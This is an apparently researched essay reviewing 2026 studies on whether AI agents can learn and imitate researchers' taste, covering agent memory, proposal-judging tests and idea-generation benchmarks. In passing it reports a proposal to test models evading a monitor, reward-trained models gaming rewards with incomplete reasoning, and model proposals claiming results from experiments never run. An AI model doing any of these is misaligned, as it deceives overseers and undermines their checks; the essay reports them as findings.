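Notes work better when something checks them. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent saved short instructions for repairing programs, but only after running tests on them. The agent scored 0.055 higher on average than one that never updated its memory, provided it stored the instructions by type of task. With a single memory for every task, it did slightly worse than the agent that never updated, because lessons from one type of task interfered with others. A test can show within minutes whether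 an instruction for repairing code helps, but nobody has a comparable test for a lesson such as "this kind of problem rarely leads anywhere".

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on research. Five frontier agents worked through series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, while another started fresh every time. Efficiency was measured as the agent's best score so far, averaged over the full 30 minutes. An agent that reaches 80 points after six minutes and never improves gets 64, and one that takes 15 minutes to reach 80 gets 40.

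| Agent | Gain in efficiency from experience | Gain in final result from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The experienced agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Their lead came from making a first valid attempt sooner or making a better one, and once Qin and colleagues corrected for both, the experienced agents did worse than the fresh ones. A better first attempt can reflect better judgement about where to start. But the agents showed no sign of having become better at deciding what to try next, the part of taste that researchers practise most.

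In a further test, four of the agents started each problem fresh but received written cards with lessons from earlier problems, the evidence for each lesson, and when it applied. Three of the agents made better first attempts with relevant cards than with cards from unrelated problems, but searched less efficiently. Final results barely changed or got worse. Some very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

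These series contained only three to five problems, and Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons once. On their artificial problems, which they built with a shared structure for agents to discover, four of the five agents benefited more from experience on every later problem than on the first. A longer series might therefore show larger gains. Even so, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which favours keeping the weights fixed, concedes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

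### How long a copy's taste would last

People acquire taste through feedback on their own choices. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who has trained many junior colleagues, advises them to learn more from each project than whether it succeeded. An agent can follow much of this advice by writing down predictions, checking them later and keeping a research log, but it may still fail to learn from what it records.

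The researcher whose lie-detecting probe turned out to detect instructions could record that fact in one sentence, and a fixed copy of her could read the note before every later project. She would probably also become more suspicious of high scores in experiments that don't involve probes. The copy would have to use the note to recognise when those scores deserved the same suspicion, and the agents with lesson cards had trouble knowing when a lesson applied.

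The faster the copy works, the sooner this matters. At 50 times human speed, it does about a year's work in a week and four years' work in a month. One commenter estimated that a context of ten million tokens would hold about a year of speech by someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. If the copy produced text at 50 times that rate, it would fill the context in about a week.

After that, the copy would have to compress its history. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compression lost 60% of the facts in an agent's memory and silently dropped some constraints on its behaviour. If every compression lost 60% of the remaining facts, about 6% of the original facts would be left after three compressions. Losing constraints may matter more than losing facts for a system whose safety depends on behaving like a particular person.

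Retraining the copy every month on new human work wouldn't keep pace with the copy's own work. Each month, the copy would do four years' work on problems its human colleagues might never have seen, while they would produce only a month of new records.

Short projects avoid most of these difficulties. The copy could finish the two-month probe project in little more than a day. The project's concepts are all in the training data, its history would fit easily in context, and people could review the results before starting a fresh copy on the next project. A copy with the fixed taste of a good researcher today would be useful for thousands of projects like this.

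A project that has to develop a new theory over several years is different, because each stage depends on concepts from the stage before. At 50 times human speed, within weeks the copy could need concepts it hasn't learned. Running more copies in parallel wouldn't help much because, if Byrnes is right, none of them could properly learn a new concept from another copy's paper until somebody retrained them. For that retraining to still be imitation, human researchers would first have to learn the concept and leave a record of using it.

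## How well models judge research

Several groups have tested whether models have research taste by asking them to judge research that others have proposed or carried out. Most used agreement tests, in which the model only has to pick an option.

### Proposals for safety research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the kind of judgement that an imitator of alignment researchers would need. They assembled 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, each with a record of which proposal an experienced researcher preferred, and measured how often 19 models made the same choice. None of the models were specially trained for the task.

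Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals that Baig and colleagues used. It started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, inferred questions that might have prompted them, and wrote new proposals in answer. After several rounds of selection and polishing, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether a model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as response delays, that help it evade the monitor. Since the same model wrote all the proposals in the same format, a judge gets little help from their style.

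Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them, working alone, read each set of three proposals, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong.

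Before these discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 17% of the disagreements they discussed, the main cause was that one of them had misread the proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. If experienced researchers agree this rarely, a model can learn little shared taste from their quick verdicts.

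Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest cases. They included a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

The estimate of human accuracy on these pairs uses scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. For each proposal, one of their two scores was drawn at random, and the proposal with the higher score in each pair was counted as preferred. This preference matched the answer in 77% of pairs, excluding seven with no usable comparison.

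The true agreement could be higher or lower than 77%. Some people score more generously than others, so comparing scores from different people adds noise. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues justified their filters by showing that agreement was highest under them, then measured the 77% on the same data, which tends to inflate the result. One researcher also set 38 of the 92 answers.

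The table shows how often six of the models chose the researchers' preferred proposal. In the last column, the models did not see the question that the two proposals answered.

| | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs from different questions | 18 pairs from the same question | Same 18 pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
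| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% | |

Most of the 19 models did about as well as guessing. Each overall score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best model, Fable 5, is only just outside the range we would expect from guessing. Even if all 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average.

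Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. As Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. It also scored 69% on pairs from different questions, which would be surprising if it were guessing, although this fell to 61% when the questions were hidden. But small changes to the test shifted other models' scores by as much as the gaps between those models. Opus 5, for example, scored 51% when asked to predict the researchers' preferences and 62% when asked for its own.

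The gap between people and models is clearer than the ranking of the models, but it is also uncertain. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get many pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without them, the estimate for researchers falls to 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%. That is too few pairs to establish an 8-point difference.

### Why the models chose badly

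The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. They saw the same instructions as the researchers, which were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question because all the proposals did so well enough. The models apparently had trouble doing this. Based on their explanations, a classifier labeled 42% of their choices between same-question proposals as resting mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

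Baig and colleagues call this an instruction-following bias. Developers reward models for doing what a user asks, so the habit may well come from post-training rather than from imitating people. If it does, some of the failure on TASTE is weak evidence about imitation. But hiding the question only brought the models up to about chance on these pairs, so the habit can't explain the whole gap.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models themselves favoured the proposal they rated more important, and their choices hardly depended on their novelty ratings. Their importance ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences.

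The correlation of 0.51 is for Opus 4.8's novelty ratings. If each rating had been a choice between the two proposals, that correlation would mean agreeing with the researchers on about 75% of pairs. When Opus 4.8 tried to predict their preferences directly, it was right on only 55%. It seems to have had relevant information that it didn't use, and hidden ability of this kind makes a failed test hard to interpret. But the analysis covered only 92 pairs, so it would need to be repeated on new proposals.

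In another version of the test, the models first read the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. This resembles learning to imitate recorded decisions, except that the model's weights don't change. It raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations show that they often turned the examples into crude rules. One model reasoned that a particular researcher usually gave a 3 and marked down projects that relied on synthetic data. Such a rule might predict a few more scores, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which project to fund.

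### Choosing a direction or a next step

Trehan and Chopra's test also gives the model a project's goal and its results so far. The models agreed with the authors 45% to 67.5% of the time. This is considerably better than the numerically similar TASTE scores, because a choice counted only if the model made it with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

We can convert these results to the more familiar scale. A model that changes its answer when the order changes agrees with the authors in exactly one of the two orders, so its average agreement in a single order is

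agreement = (share agreeing in both orders) + ½ × (share that changed with the order)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 67.5% + ½ × 17.5%, or about 76%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the eight, it gives 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The people in the pilot saw each question in one order only, so their 61% can be compared with scores on this scale. But the comparison doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro has better judgement than researchers. The participants answered only 23 of the 80 questions between them and could skip any they disliked. Most were not experienced researchers. Six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and the group's median experience of machine learning was three years.

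The models also tended to reject the same directions. On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four of the eight models chose against the authors in both orders. If each model had done so independently at the average rate, we would expect about 11 such questions. Perhaps the alternative was better on some of them. But if the models share a bias, a developer can't remove it by taking a vote among them.

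In one case, two models chose different research directions because they interpreted the same results differently. A system for generating and testing research ideas had managed to run over 90% of its ideas, but it succeeded less often with the more complex ones, and training it with rewards had not improved its best results. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded from the 90% that running ideas was no longer the problem, and chose to change the training. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, concluded from the weaker results on complex ideas that running them was the bottleneck, and chose to improve how the system runs ideas. The authors agreed with GPT-OSS, though both readings are reasonable.

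The results were more favourable in Anthropic's study of 129 detours by its own researchers. In 51% of cases, the Claude model acting as judge preferred the next step suggested by Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%.

Anthropic warns that this isn't an equal comparison of models and people, because it deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. Suppose a researcher and a model each pick a good step 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Among the moments when the researcher picked badly, the model picks well 70% of the time and wins. In the other 30%, both picked badly, so the judge chooses each about half the time. The model therefore wins about 85% of these comparisons despite being no better than the researcher.

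If the model instead makes a mistake whenever the researcher does, it wins only 50% of the time. Equal skill could therefore produce any result from 50% to 85% in this example, so we can't tell from a result of 64% who has the better judgement.

The judge's hindsight can also make a model with poor judgment look better than the researcher. Suppose 80% of crashes of a certain kind come from a memory fault and 20% from a bad setting. A sensible researcher checks the memory first, and takes a detour whenever the setting is the cause. If a test included only those detours, a model that always checks the setting first would beat the researcher every time. In ordinary use, that model would check the wrong thing first in 80% of crashes.

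Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results, while it already had the results of what the researcher did. It may also have favored a well-written suggestion over the short instruction that a busy researcher typed.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points. Later models may also have become better at writing what a Claude judge likes. Still, we would expect this result, because the written record contains far more next steps than choices of problem.

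### Training on publication decisions

All of these models had only general training. Other researchers have trained models on records of judgement, which is closer to how a developer would build an imitator.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, based their test on journals' publication decisions. They rewrote recent papers from eight fields as short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and sorted each field's journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). The task was to read a pitch and say which tier of journal had published the paper, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

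The researchers trained a model on several thousand older pitches, adjusting it to give each pitch's recorded tier a high probability. They computed the loss only on the tier, not on the wording of the pitch. This is imitation learning, but the model imitates a whole field's publishing system rather than one researcher.

In management, the field they studied most closely, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to judge the same 120 pitches.

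| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best frontier model | 38.8% |
| A model rewarded for correct predictions | 40.3% |
| Junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
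| Four models trained to copy the decisions | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority votes exclude tied pitches. The editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, and only about three editors rated each one.

The frontier models rated the pitches too highly. Six of the eleven put none in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. Gong and colleagues attribute the high ratings to later training that rewards models for answers people like.

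They describe the frontier models as close to chance, but another of their tests suggests that these models could tell better pitches from worse ones. When three of them had to choose which of two pitches came from the higher tier, they were right 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 76% of the time before training on publication decisions and 84% afterwards. Much of what the frontier models lacked was therefore probably knowledge of where each tier begins and ends.

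The editors agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on which tier each belonged to. They also judged them without the methods and results they would normally see. The comparison therefore shows that the trained models are better than editors at guessing a journal's tier from a pitch alone, which isn't an editor's job.

### Taste or a feel for journals

A trained model might do well on this task by learning which topics and phrases are common in prestigious journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this because the same models scored close to chance before training. They say the untrained models would have used surface cues if those cues revealed the tier. That doesn't follow, because a model can detect a cue without linking it to the right tier, and training could teach it that link.

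They also shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, removing much of the framing that a model might have relied on. The trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the score of a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. So two models can score about the same on full pitches even though one depends far more on how an idea is presented.

The models also learned something fairly specific to one field. When Gong and colleagues tested the management models on the other seven fields, the best averaged 37.9%. Models trained on each field's own decisions did much better, with the best reaching 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. A general sense for good questions should have carried over further, although fields may differ in what makes a question good.

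A model trained only on management papers published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on newer papers. The first model put too many pitches in the top tier because competition for places in the best journals had increased. A model that copied an editor's judgment and was never updated would go out of date in the same way.

Journal tier is a better proxy for quality than popularity is, since an editor decides before anyone can cite the paper. But it measures what a field's editors and reviewers accept, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias against novel work. Every pitch also came from a published paper, so the data leaves out ideas that every journal rejected or that researchers dropped before writing them up.

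### Training on citations

Tong and colleagues rewarded models for predicting which of two papers was more popular, as measured by citations. The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs of titles and abstracts. This is outcome-based training, because no person demonstrates the reasoning or the choice.

Their best trained model, which has 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, an answer counted only if the model gave it with the pair in both orders. It also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, so it hadn't just memorised which papers were famous.

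The gains of the smallest models are misleading. One with 1.5 billion parameters went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but it started far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero under this rule, so much of the small model's improvement must have come from learning to answer consistently.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any of this training. It may have had an advantage, because the test papers came out by the end of 2024 and its training data could have included discussion of the successful ones. Even so, its score suggests that general training can teach a model a lot about what gets cited. Among models from one family that also lacked this training, scores rose with size, from 50.2% at 7 billion parameters to 63.5% at 32 billion.

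We would expect this whether imitating text taught the model taste or just what is fashionable. In one example, the trained model correctly chose a paper on an algorithm for reward training over one on generating training data, after considering how broad the topic was, how long interest in it would last and how citations build up. These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but none concerns whether the method works.

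### Training on experimental results

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses results instead of opinions to determine which of two methods is better. Its 11,488 pairs of methods come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a shared test. A model reads the research goal and a description of each method, without names or results, and predicts which method scored higher. Almost all of the leaderboards used for training concerned language processing.

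Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained simply to output the recorded winner, was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training procedure was the same as in imitation learning, since it made the recorded answer more likely. But the recorded answers were results rather than researchers' choices, so the model wasn't imitating researchers' judgement.

Mule and colleagues also built a version that explains its prediction. They first trained it to imitate explanations, including some that GPT-5 wrote for pairs it had judged correctly, and then rewarded it for correct predictions. It was right 71.35% of the time. When they used rewards without the imitation stage, the model learned to get rewards without proper reasoning and left its explanations incomplete.

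The untrained model's score is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract gives it as 30% and the introduction as 20.13%, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing if every answer counted. A model that scores this low must be failing at more than judgement, for example by giving inconsistent or unusable answers. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore a better guide to what the training added.

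This is the only one of these studies that uses a measured result as the correct answer, so neither fame nor a persuasive description can make a method win. Mule and colleagues checked their test descriptions by hand and removed remaining statements about performance. They report that their models can also predict results outside language processing.

But a leaderboard score is a narrow measure of success. A method can win by using more computing power or by fitting the test too closely, and researchers may learn more from one that comes third. The training and test methods also came largely from the same leaderboards and years, so the model could learn which families of methods tend to win on a particular test. Researchers have useful intuitions of this kind too, but these help least with a method unlike any before it.

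### Copying compared with rewards

Two of these studies used the same records to train models both by copying the recorded answer and by rewards, and copying scored higher in both. It scored 55.0% or more against 40.3% for rewards in Gong and colleagues' study, and 77.1% against 71.35% in Mule and colleagues'. This is encouraging for imitation because it means a model can learn to judge from decisions alone, without the reasons behind them.

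However, the models trained with rewards also had to reason in words before answering, while the copying models answered at once, so the reasoning rather than the rewards may have made them less accurate. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with extensive reasoning than without it (31.2% against 32.3%), and they suggest that people, too, can judge less well when they have to put their reasons into words. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning on TASTE, so reasoning doesn't make every model worse at every task. Tong and colleagues' results also show that rewards can teach a model to predict a community's verdict, given hundreds of thousands of examples.

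Nobody has yet trained a model on safety researchers' decisions at the scale Gong and colleagues used. Their smallest training set had about 2,100 examples, while in TASTE, ten researchers judged 135 proposals. Collecting 2,100 proposals with the same care would take more than 15 times as much work, and safety research has far fewer people who could do it than management research does.

### Which choices of taste the results reach

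These studies cover different parts of taste, so a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another.

| Study | What the model judges | Choice it reaches | How the model learned to judge | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Short proposals | Problem and approach together | General training | A confident researcher's preference |
| Trehan and Chopra | The next direction for a project | Next step, on the scale of a whole project | General training | The authors' recommendation |
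| Anthropic | The next move in a work session | Next step | General training | A Claude model's verdict with hindsight |
| Gong and colleagues | A research question without methods or results | Problem | Copying decisions | Journal prestige |
| Tong and colleagues | Titles and abstracts of finished papers | Problem and approach, after the work is done | Rewards for correct predictions | Popularity |
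| Mule and colleagues | Two methods for the same goal | Approach | Copying results, or rewards for correct predictions | Score on a shared test |

The evidence on how well models judge which problems are worth working on is the hardest to interpret. Models can learn what prestigious journals publish and what other researchers cite, which helps identify problems that a field already values. In alignment, researchers disagree about which problems matter. In the only direct test there, most models scored near chance, and the experts agreed only on selected pairs.

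The evidence on approaches is better, but it comes from tasks with a fixed goal and a score. If the researcher with the lie-detecting probes had a shared test for lie detection, a model like Mule and colleagues' might help her choose between two kinds of probe, but it couldn't help her judge whether the test measured lying.

None of the studies directly tests how well models choose which results to trust. Trehan and Chopra give models a project's results as established facts, and Gong and colleagues remove all results. Some of Anthropic's detours may have begun with a misleading result, but the study doesn't score that separately. Researchers could test this choice by giving models early results from finished projects, including some that later proved wrong, and asking which ones they would check again before building on them.

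## How good and how original models' research ideas are

Most models did little better than guessing on TASTE, the test of judging safety proposals from Anthropic. But some people who judge other researchers' proposals badly have good ideas of their own, and the same could be true of models.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto with over 100 researchers in language processing, found that reviewers rated models' ideas as more novel than people's. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), by the same three, examined what happened when people carried out both models' and people's ideas. The models' initial advantage narrowed, as Zhong and colleagues note, so the qualities reviewers liked on paper didn't reliably make an idea work.

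### Predicting what a field will publish

IdeaTaste, the population test by Zhong and colleagues, compares models' ideas with what researchers went on to do. It covers four areas of AI: machine learning systems (how to train and run models efficiently), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. In each area, Zhong and colleagues picked 20 to 22 landmark papers, collected the papers that cite them, and added every paper cited by at least two of the papers they had collected. Each area's collection runs to the end of 2025 and contains between 30,000 and 95,000 papers. They compared the models' ideas with 11,566 human papers from January to August 2026.

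Each AI agent wrote one proposal. It received a written definition of its area and had 20 steps to search the 2025 collection, take notes and draft. It could read titles and abstracts but no full papers, and it could cite only what it had found. Some agents chose their own subject and others received a topic. A third group saw a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, and a fourth received a topic and could read earlier agents' proposals. Six models worked in all four settings and, including some larger runs, produced more than 90,000 proposals.

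The citation score starts from the overlap between two reference lists, which is the number of papers on both lists divided by the number on either. If a proposal cites 10 papers, a 2026 paper cites 20, and 5 of these are the same, the overlap is 5/25 = 0.2. Let a be the average over proposals of each one's best overlap with any 2026 paper, and b the average over 2026 papers of each one's best overlap with any proposal. Then

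citation score = 2ab / (a + b)

A set of proposals has to cover the field to score well. If all 300 proposals dealt with one popular problem, a might be 0.20 but b only 0.02, and the score would be about 0.04. The idea score is the weighted share of the human papers' content that also appears in at least one proposal.

On average, the models' proposals matched the human papers about 26% as well as the human papers matched one another on citations, and about 18% as well on ideas. No set of proposals reached half the human level on either measure. In absolute terms, the proposals covered about 2% of the content of the human ideas, while the human papers covered about 12% of one another's.

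The human level is an unfair target, though. Researchers writing 2026 papers could read each other's drafts during the year, and some were continuing their own earlier projects, whereas the agents' reading stopped in December. Published approaches had also held up in experiments, which the agents couldn't run. Each human paper had over a thousand others to match, compared with 300 proposals, but this seems to matter less, because scores rose slowly and then levelled off when Zhong and colleagues generated up to 17 times as many proposals. The 18% therefore overstates the difference in taste, by an amount nobody has measured.

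### Problems and approaches

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on but not the concrete approaches it takes. For each part of an idea, the table shows how often a human paper had a match among the models' proposals, averaged over the four areas. The proposals come from agents that were given a topic.

| Part of the idea | Matched by other human papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
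|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 13.7% | 3.1% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Like people, both models match problems far more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Llama reached about 30% of the human level on both problems and approaches. DeepSeek reached 10% on problems, 7% on approaches and 2% on plans. Both models were already well behind people on problems, and only DeepSeek fell much further behind on the details. These figures are small enough that errors by the language model that judged the matches could also affect them noticeably. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87.5% of approaches and 72.5% of plans, but it had marked about half the pairs in that sample as matches.

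Labels for the task and method in each document give Zhong and colleagues better support for their conclusion. In automated research, DeepSeek agents with access to earlier proposals covered about 94% of the tasks in the human papers, weighted by how common each task was, and 91% of the methods. But they covered only half of the combinations of task and method, even though their proposals contained twice as many combinations each as the human papers.

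One example shows what a missed approach can look like. Some language models contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. On a device with little memory, most experts sit in slow storage and take time to fetch. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the router, which selects the experts, to reuse recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B wrote two proposals for the same problem. One was to train the router to reuse experts, which matched the paper, although Qwen came out later and the paper might have been in its training data. The other was to leave the model unchanged, guess from the prompt's topic which experts it would need, and fetch them early. This second proposal counts as a miss, but a sensible engineer might have tried it first.

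Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, found a similar split after giving a model much more help. For each of 152 papers chosen for talks at a leading 2026 conference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a general research direction and summaries of the papers cited, then proposed several ideas. Another model checked these ideas against a list of elements from the real paper. The closest idea for each paper fully recovered 42% of the elements describing the problem, but only 12% of those describing the method and 12% of those describing the motivation. The research direction given to the model explains some of its higher score on the problem. The low score on motivation suggests that the finding that models share people's motivations depends on how detailed the comparison is.

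These ideas were mostly combinations. Si and colleagues checked 20 by hand and found that 17 mainly joined elements of the papers provided, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. A language model that classified all the ideas put the share at 78.4%. Zhong and colleagues cite another study, which sorted ideas with a taxonomy and also found that models' ideas covered a narrower range than people's. Combining the papers at hand is a reasonable way to produce an idea in a few minutes. It is also easy to imitate from the literature, because most papers explain which earlier work they build on but far fewer describe the years in which a researcher became dissatisfied with that work.

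The same model came closest to the human papers when writing up research. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.29 for its best ideas, 0.36 for designing experiments and 0.65 for writing a paper from given findings. An imitator that had learned only surface output would show this pattern, but so might any competent writer, because the writing task came with the most information, including the idea, the plan and the results.

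### What reviewers thought of the proposals

In their blind review, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers. Each document received two reviews, based on its title, abstract and a short summary. The table shows average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | 2026 papers | Models' proposals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
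| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 9 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 12 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20 |

Reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five probability bands, so 25 points correspond to one band. On average, they put the papers close to the 50–70% band and the proposals in the 30–50% band.

The proposals come closest to human work on presentation and fall furthest behind on whether they would succeed. This fits the surface-output hypothesis, but the human papers had an advantage on the question of success because they described finished work. The abstracts that Zhong and colleagues reprint include results. The paper about reusing experts, for example, reports a 26% increase in reuse, and a reviewer who has read that needs little foresight to expect success. A fairer comparison would use abstracts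 with the results removed, or the human researchers' own proposals from before they ran any experiments.

Some proposals also claimed results. DeepSeek wrote "We validate" in the abstract of a proposal about adapting world models to new environments, then gave performance figures for experiments nobody had run. We would expect this from a model trained on finished papers.

The blinding also mostly failed. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, and they may have expected less of work they thought was AI-generated. If so, part of the 20-point difference reflects their opinion of AI. Their success at spotting the proposals also suggests that the models had not copied even the surface of human research well.

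DeepSeek's proposals were rather good. They scored above the human papers on presentation (75.0), soundness (51.0) and contribution (63.5), but 9 points below them on expected success. Reported results could plausibly explain a gap of that size. These figures are rough because the sample included only 16 proposals from each model.

### Why the weakest model matched the most human ideas

Llama 4 Scout had the most matches and the worst reviews, and the other models nearly follow the same pattern. The table's idea scores are averages over the four areas for agents that had a topic and access to earlier proposals. The reviewed proposals came from the other three settings.

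| | Idea score | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Human papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

If the idea score measured taste, better models should get higher scores. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't imply high quality. A model can score well by following the field, even when the field's papers are weak. Human researchers often have unmatched ideas too, and reviewers rated their unmatched papers about as highly as their matched papers.

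Vagueness might explain Llama's lead. The instructions for judging matches were to ignore differences in the level of detail, so a vague plan to compare a method with standard baselines has many chances to match something. Llama's score of 13.5 for soundness suggests that its proposals were vague. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure vagueness, but they could test this explanation by having one model rewrite all the proposals at the same level of detail and then rescoring them.

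Another possibility is that more outcome-based training has moved newer models away from human choices. The two models from 2025 averaged 3.1% on ideas, compared with 1.7% for the four from 2026, but that difference is mostly due to Llama. Haiku 4.5, also from 2025, did about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came out nine months later. Memory of the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have helped the newer models. Gemini's training data ends in March 2026, and relative to the human level, it did about equally well on papers from before and after that date.

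The models may also have been following instructions, since the prompt told agents that their proposal must be new relative to the papers they found and that "incrementally tuning a retrieved paper is not a proposal". Researchers often publish incremental work. In automated research, the 2026 papers shared 10% of their content with earlier literature by the same weighted measure, while DeepSeek's proposals shared 4% to 6%. A model that follows the prompt more closely will look less like a human research community, whether or not it could imitate one. Trehan and Chopra found that some models chose differently when asked to predict what researchers would do, and the same change of wording would be worth trying here.

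### How alike the ideas are

Running many copies of an imitator works much less well if they all have the same idea. Zhong and colleagues compared each proposal with the most similar ones from the same model and setting, and measured the share of its content that appeared in none of them. Human papers average 86% on this measure. When agents chose their own subjects, K2 Horizon averaged 53%, DeepSeek 34% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 16%, which means that 84% of a typical Gemini proposal's content, by weight, also appeared in another of its 300 proposals.

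In automated research, DeepSeek agents choosing freely wrote 1,136 proposals that covered only 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the same number of human papers. Building benchmarks made up 27% of their method labels, compared with 7% of the human ones. By contrast, at least 99% of Gemini's proposals in every area were for new methods, so it almost never suggested analysing something that already existed.

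Much of this repetition comes from giving every agent the same starting point. When agents were assigned topics and could see earlier proposals, the figure rose to 55% for Gemini and 81% for K2 Horizon. A developer could therefore make the agents' ideas more varied with fairly little effort, but whoever assigns the topics then partly chooses the problem.

### How many hints a frontier model needs

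None of the six models in IdeaTaste was a leading company's flagship. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested five stronger models on 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026, after screening for papers that models might have memorised.

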